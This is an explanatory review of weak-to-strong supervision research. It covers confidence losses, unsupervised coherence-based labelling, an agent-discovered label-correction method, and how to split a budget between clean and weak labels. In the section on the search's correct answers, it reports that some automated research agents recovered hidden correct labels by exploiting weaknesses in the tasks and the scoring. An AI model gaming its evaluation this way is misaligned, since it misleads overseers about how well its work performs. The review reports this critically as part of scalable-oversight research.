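A strong student may already have the knowledge to identify some of its supervisor's wrong labels. Students often correct such errors even when they are trained only to match the labels, and several methods try to strengthen this effect by using the student's own predictions to help determine the labels.

### Mixing the student's answer into the label

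Burns and colleagues did this with an extra term in the training loss, which they called an auxiliary confidence loss. Let s be the student's probability that an answer is correct, and w the weak supervisor's. The student's *hardened* prediction h is 1 if s is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. Then

loss = (1 − α) × penalty for s against w + α × penalty for s against h

where both penalties are logarithmic and α sets how much the student's own opinion counts. This is the same as training the student on a single mixed label:

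mixed label = (1 − α)w + αh

Suppose the student gives an answer a 0.9 chance of being correct, the supervisor gives it 0.3, and the threshold is one half. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.3, which would reverse its answer. With α at 0.75, the mixed label is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student keeps its answer with slightly less confidence. If the supervisor was right, however, the student keeps a wrong answer.

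Burns and colleagues raised α steadily from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once α reaches 0.5, the mixed label can no longer favour a different answer from the student's hardened one, however sure the supervisor is. In the example, the mixed label crosses one half to the student's side when α is about 0.29, less than 8 per cent of the way through training. After that, weak labels can change the student's answer only indirectly, through what it learns from other examples.

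A student could satisfy the second term by giving every example the same answer. To prevent this, the researchers set the threshold so that exactly half of the examples in each training batch counted as correct. That suited their yes-or-no datasets, which they had balanced. If only 10 per cent of the proofs in a batch were valid, the same rule would wrongly count at least another 40 per cent as valid. For unbalanced data, they suggest using the weak supervisor's predictions to estimate what share of examples should count as correct, but a supervisor who approves too many examples would then also make the threshold too low.

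With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. In a few of the best cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than the weak labels it had trained on. The confidence loss also made the choice of when to stop training matter less. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, using the correct answers instead of the weak labels to choose the stopping point raised PGR by about 0.15 with ordinary training and by only 0.05 with the confidence loss.

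Smaller students did slightly worse with this loss than with ordinary training. The loss also helped little, or did harm, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels. When the researchers stated the supervisor's label in every question, average PGR was only 0.046 and varied widely between tasks. The batch rule is practical only when there are few possible answers, so the method doesn't carry over directly to choosing chess moves or writing proofs.

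Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tried a confidence loss with an 8-billion-parameter student. At every labelling budget they tested, the loss either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by a point. This fits the earlier finding that the loss helps mainly when the student is much stronger than its supervisor.

A simpler idea is to drop the labels the supervisor is least sure of. Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5 to 20 per cent of examples where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were only about 60 per cent accurate, but not when they were 70 to 80 per cent accurate.

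### Labels without a supervisor

If the student's predictions are good enough to override the supervisor's labels, a developer could try training without the supervisor. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) did so in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using internal coherence maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model, and the developer then trains the model on them.

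The labels have to fit together in two ways. They should be *mutually predictable*, which means that the model can infer each label when its prompt contains all the other labelled examples. They should also be logically consistent, so two different answers to the same sum can't both be right, and if response A is better than B, then B can't be better than A. The algorithm tries to maximise

score = k × Σ log P(label | all other labelled examples) − contradictions

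where k starts at 50.

For example, the four statements to label might be that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests. The labels false, true, false, true all follow from one idea of harmlessness. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other three, the score is 50 × 4 × log 0.9, or about −21.

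Labelling all four statements "true" creates contradictions but makes each label easy to predict. If each label has a probability of 0.95, predictability contributes −10. The formula then subtracts 4, because it counts each of the two contradictory pairs twice. The total is −14, which is higher than the score for the sensible labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found that maximising the score left many contradictions, so their search fixes them directly.

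1. It gives eight examples random labels.
2. It picks another example, labelled or not, and gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent alternatives and takes the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it may still keep the change, but this becomes less likely the larger the fall and the longer the search has run.

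The search can recover from a bad start because it revisits earlier labels. When the researchers made all eight initial labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

The table shows how accurate Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters were after training on labels from different sources.

| Task | Correct labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to grade-school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
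| Judging answers that may repeat common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 65.5% (one person's labels) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On the last task, five people were right only about 60 per cent of the time. The model had learned something in pretraining that they couldn't have taught it, and the search brought it out.

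Wen, Ankner and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They labelled 5,000 comparisons with a version of their algorithm, trained a reward model on the labels, and ran reinforcement learning against it. A company reward model based on Claude Opus 4 gave the assistant about the same average score as one trained on production-quality human labels. The unsupervised assistant scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. Because another model assigned these scores, a higher score may not mean a more correct answer.

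To test whether the models simply tolerated wrong labels, the researchers made a second set of equally accurate labels with random errors. Models did substantially worse with these labels in their prompts. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports the same result for predicting different groups' opinions.

This is compatible with the evidence that random errors do less harm than systematic ones, because random errors need a lot of data to cancel out, and these prompts held only as many examples as would fit, such as 160. The errors in ICM labels are also mostly ones the model would probably have made anyway, so they do little harm. For the same reason, the labels can't correct errors that the model makes consistently.

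### When the labels follow the wrong concept

Wen, Ankner and colleagues designed one task to make their own method fail. In each pair of poems, the better one was whichever mentioned the sun. Mentioning the sun has nothing to do with how the model judges poems, and the algorithm did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization (2026)* proves more generally that this kind of self-training succeeds when the pretrained model's prior closely matches the process that produced the data.

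A person with a private rule about poems would soon notice that the model doesn't share it. It is harder to notice that the labels follow a different concept when that concept is also in the data and overlaps with the intended one. Canavan and colleagues also tested unsupervised methods on data with such distractions. One method, which is related to ICM but needs less compute, repeatedly labels the examples using its own previous labels. According to Canavan and colleagues, its labels are about as accurate as ICM's. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, had already compared simple methods like this one with training on correct labels.

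In a test on maths solutions, the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by more than 10 points for most methods. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation instead, and by less than 2 when it was in a different tense. The researchers suggest that the methods find whatever stands out most to the model, and that the character's agreement stands out more than grammar.

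Nearly every other method's answers also matched the speaker's politics more closely than the facts on the political statements that had misled the number-comparison classifier. When the task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

The methods also did poorly on unbalanced data. Canavan and colleagues tried to rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones, using unlabelled training sets that were 99 or 100 per cent safe. No method that learned from these sets had an AUC above 0.75. A developer looking for rare sabotage would have similarly unbalanced data and, without correct labels, could not tell that the method had failed.

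Canavan and colleagues didn't test the confidence loss or any method that finetunes the whole model. The confidence loss starts from weak labels, which could steer the student towards the right concept early in training, but only if those labels distinguish the right concept from the distracting one.

### A search for better ways to use weak labels

The Claude agents described earlier looked for methods that combine weak labels with the strong model's knowledge. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. Both models were small enough that each training run took under two hours. Each of the three tasks had a second test set that differed from the training data.

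| Task | Training and first test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chat response | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Judging maths solutions | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME competitions, 2024 and 2025 |
| Judging programs | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

On the chat task, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that shared their findings and code reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the human-tuned methods. Their work cost about $18,000. Agents that started without different research directions quickly settled on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the human score.

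One method achieves a PGR of 0.93 while relying little on the weak labels. It first looks inside the student for a direction along which opposite claims get opposite, confident scores. The direction doesn't indicate which end means "better", so the method picks the end that agrees with the majority of the weak labels. It then gives more weight in training to examples where the direction and the weak label agree, and later adjusts the student to give confident answers that stay the same when the two responses are swapped.

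### Estimating when the weak teacher is wrong

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, corrects the labels explicitly. It estimates how reliable the weak teacher is on each comparison, then works out which response is probably better. Natarajan and colleagues' earlier correction used two error rates for the whole dataset, whereas this method's rates vary by comparison and don't have to be supplied.

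1. Before any training, ask the strong model which response is better, A or B, using several wordings and both orders. Three wordings and two orders give six *margins*, each the log of the model's probability for A minus the log of its probability for B.
2. For each comparison, record how confident the weak teacher was, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether they favour the same response as the weak label.
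3. Fit a formula that turns these four numbers into two rates: how often the teacher picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. The fit chooses the formula that makes the observed weak labels most likely.
4. Combine the teacher's label, its estimated reliability and the strong model's opinion by Bayes' rule, to get a new probability that A is better.
5. Adjust how sharp the new probabilities are, and finetune the student on them.
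6. Replace the original model's opinions with the trained student's, estimate the teacher's reliability again, and recompute the labels. The method repeats this cycle twice.

Suppose the strong model gives A an 80 per cent chance of being better, but the weak teacher picks B. On comparisons like this one, the teacher is estimated to pick A 70 per cent of the time when A is better and 20 per cent when B is better. It therefore picks B 30 per cent of the time in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, so

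chance that A is better = 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.6

The new label favours A, against the teacher. The next table changes one estimate at a time.

| Strong model's chance for A | Teacher picks A when A is better / when B is better | New chance for A after the teacher picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% / 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 90% / 10% | 31% |
| 80% | 50% / 50% | 80% |
| 52% | 70% / 20% | 29% |

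When the teacher and the strong model disagree, the method follows the teacher's label if the teacher is reliable and gives it no weight if the teacher is guessing. In the last row, the strong model favors almost neither label, so the method keeps the teacher's label whether or not it is right.

### When the student is wrong or hard to read

If B was the better response in the first row, the method has replaced a correct label with a wrong one. More data won't prevent this, because the method estimates the teacher's reliability partly from the strong model's predictions. A supervisor might correctly reject induction proofs that have no base case, while the strong model approves them with high confidence. The data would then show a confident model consistently disagreeing with the teacher, just as they would if the teacher were wrong. Li and Cai's indistinguishable situations have the same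 structure.

The transfer tests show how much a method can depend on the strong model's initial answers. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to the maths and programming tasks, retuning only the settings. According to Anthropic, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the best human-tuned score. The second had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. Wen, Qiu and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the answers the strong model gives before training, which were much weaker on code.

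A model may also know the answer without readily giving it. The researchers tried the label-correcting method just described on Claude Sonnet 4, using human comparisons of responses for helpfulness. The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The original model's margins between the two responses were too small to correct many labels, as in the last row of the table.

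The researchers had only asked the model to pick A or B with a single token. They suspect that letting it reason first, or scoring it another way, might draw out more of its knowledge. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective. According to the technical account, however, it was the label-correcting method, which scored 0.78, well below the agents' best score of 0.97. The trial therefore found no gain from one method, and it does not establish how the 0.97 method would perform in production.

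### The correct answers behind the search

The researchers kept the correct labels out of the agents' workspaces, but the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR, which depends on the correct labels. After each submission, an agent could use the PGR to decide what to keep, so a reliable judge was guiding the whole search. Wen, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning data that helps to choose a method and so can't test it fairly. Some agents also worked out some of the correct labels by exploiting weaknesses in the tasks and the scoring.

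Picking the highest of many scores overstates how well the method works, even if nobody cheats. If 100 methods are equally good and random error shifts each measured PGR by about 0.05, the highest will on average be about 0.125 too high, which is far too little to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97. A bigger risk is that the search finds methods that suit only these models and this dataset, so the transfer tests are better evidence than the highest score. Even those tests needed correct labels to show that one method helped on code and the other did harm.

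Earlier work used correct answers in a similar way, though less intensively. Burns and colleagues checked their students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, but held out their largest model and about half of the language datasets. Wen, Ankner and colleagues adjusted the weight k in their score without correct labels, by watching how fast the search ran, but still needed those labels to find out that the method had worked on maths and failed on poems.

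### A few clean labels or many weak ones

A developer who can obtain some correct labels has to decide how to divide the budget between correct and weak labels. Mallen and Belrose studied this with yes-or-no language tasks, using Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. They assumed that a correct label costs $1 and a weak label 10 cents. The student trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three datasets.

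| Budget | Best share of labels that are weak | Accuracy | Accuracy with two worked examples in each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

A small budget buys too few clean labels to train on, but it buys enough weak ones to give the student roughly the right training signal. At $257, the best mixture is roughly 135 clean labels and 1,200 weak ones. At that budget, the student has learned most of what the weak labels can teach it, and clean labels improve it further. At $1,025, only about 4 per cent of the money goes to weak labels.

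The worked examples in the last column probably help by showing the student which task to do, since it hardly mattered whether their labels were right. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the clean labels for the examples on which the student was least confident after its weak training. At $257, this gave 79 per cent instead of 77, a difference that could be due to chance.

Larger students needed fewer clean labels. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, 1,024 clean labels didn't reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but 256 brought out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini reached 92 per cent with ten. But OpenAI had already trained that model to answer questions, and exam questions are familiar material, so ten labels may be much less effective on a new kind of task.

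The prices leave out two costs. The weak supervisor was trained on 8,000 correct labels that aren't counted in the budget. This is reasonable if the supervisor represents a person whose education someone else has paid for, but not if a developer has to build the supervisor. Mallen and Belrose also chose the best mixture by comparing accuracies on correctly labelled test data, which a developer would have to buy too. Their results changed little with the price of weak labels, but a clean label for a research-level proof may cost thousands of times as much as a quick opinion, and they didn't test a gap that wide.

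Clean labels are easier to get for an easier task, and Canavan and colleagues tested whether they could replace clean labels for the target task. A 70-billion-parameter model's classifier, trained only on number comparisons, ranked malicious commands above safe ones with an AUC of 0.87, higher than any unsupervised method achieved with unbalanced data. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the AUC was only 0.67. Combining easy labels with unsupervised training helped with distracting features only sometimes.

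A developer also needs clean labels to check whether any of these corrections worked. If the student changes its answer on a tenth of the examples, about 150 clean labels are enough to distinguish a 5-point gain from no gain at the usual statistical standard. For a half-point gain, like the one on Claude Sonnet 4, the developer would need about 15,000.
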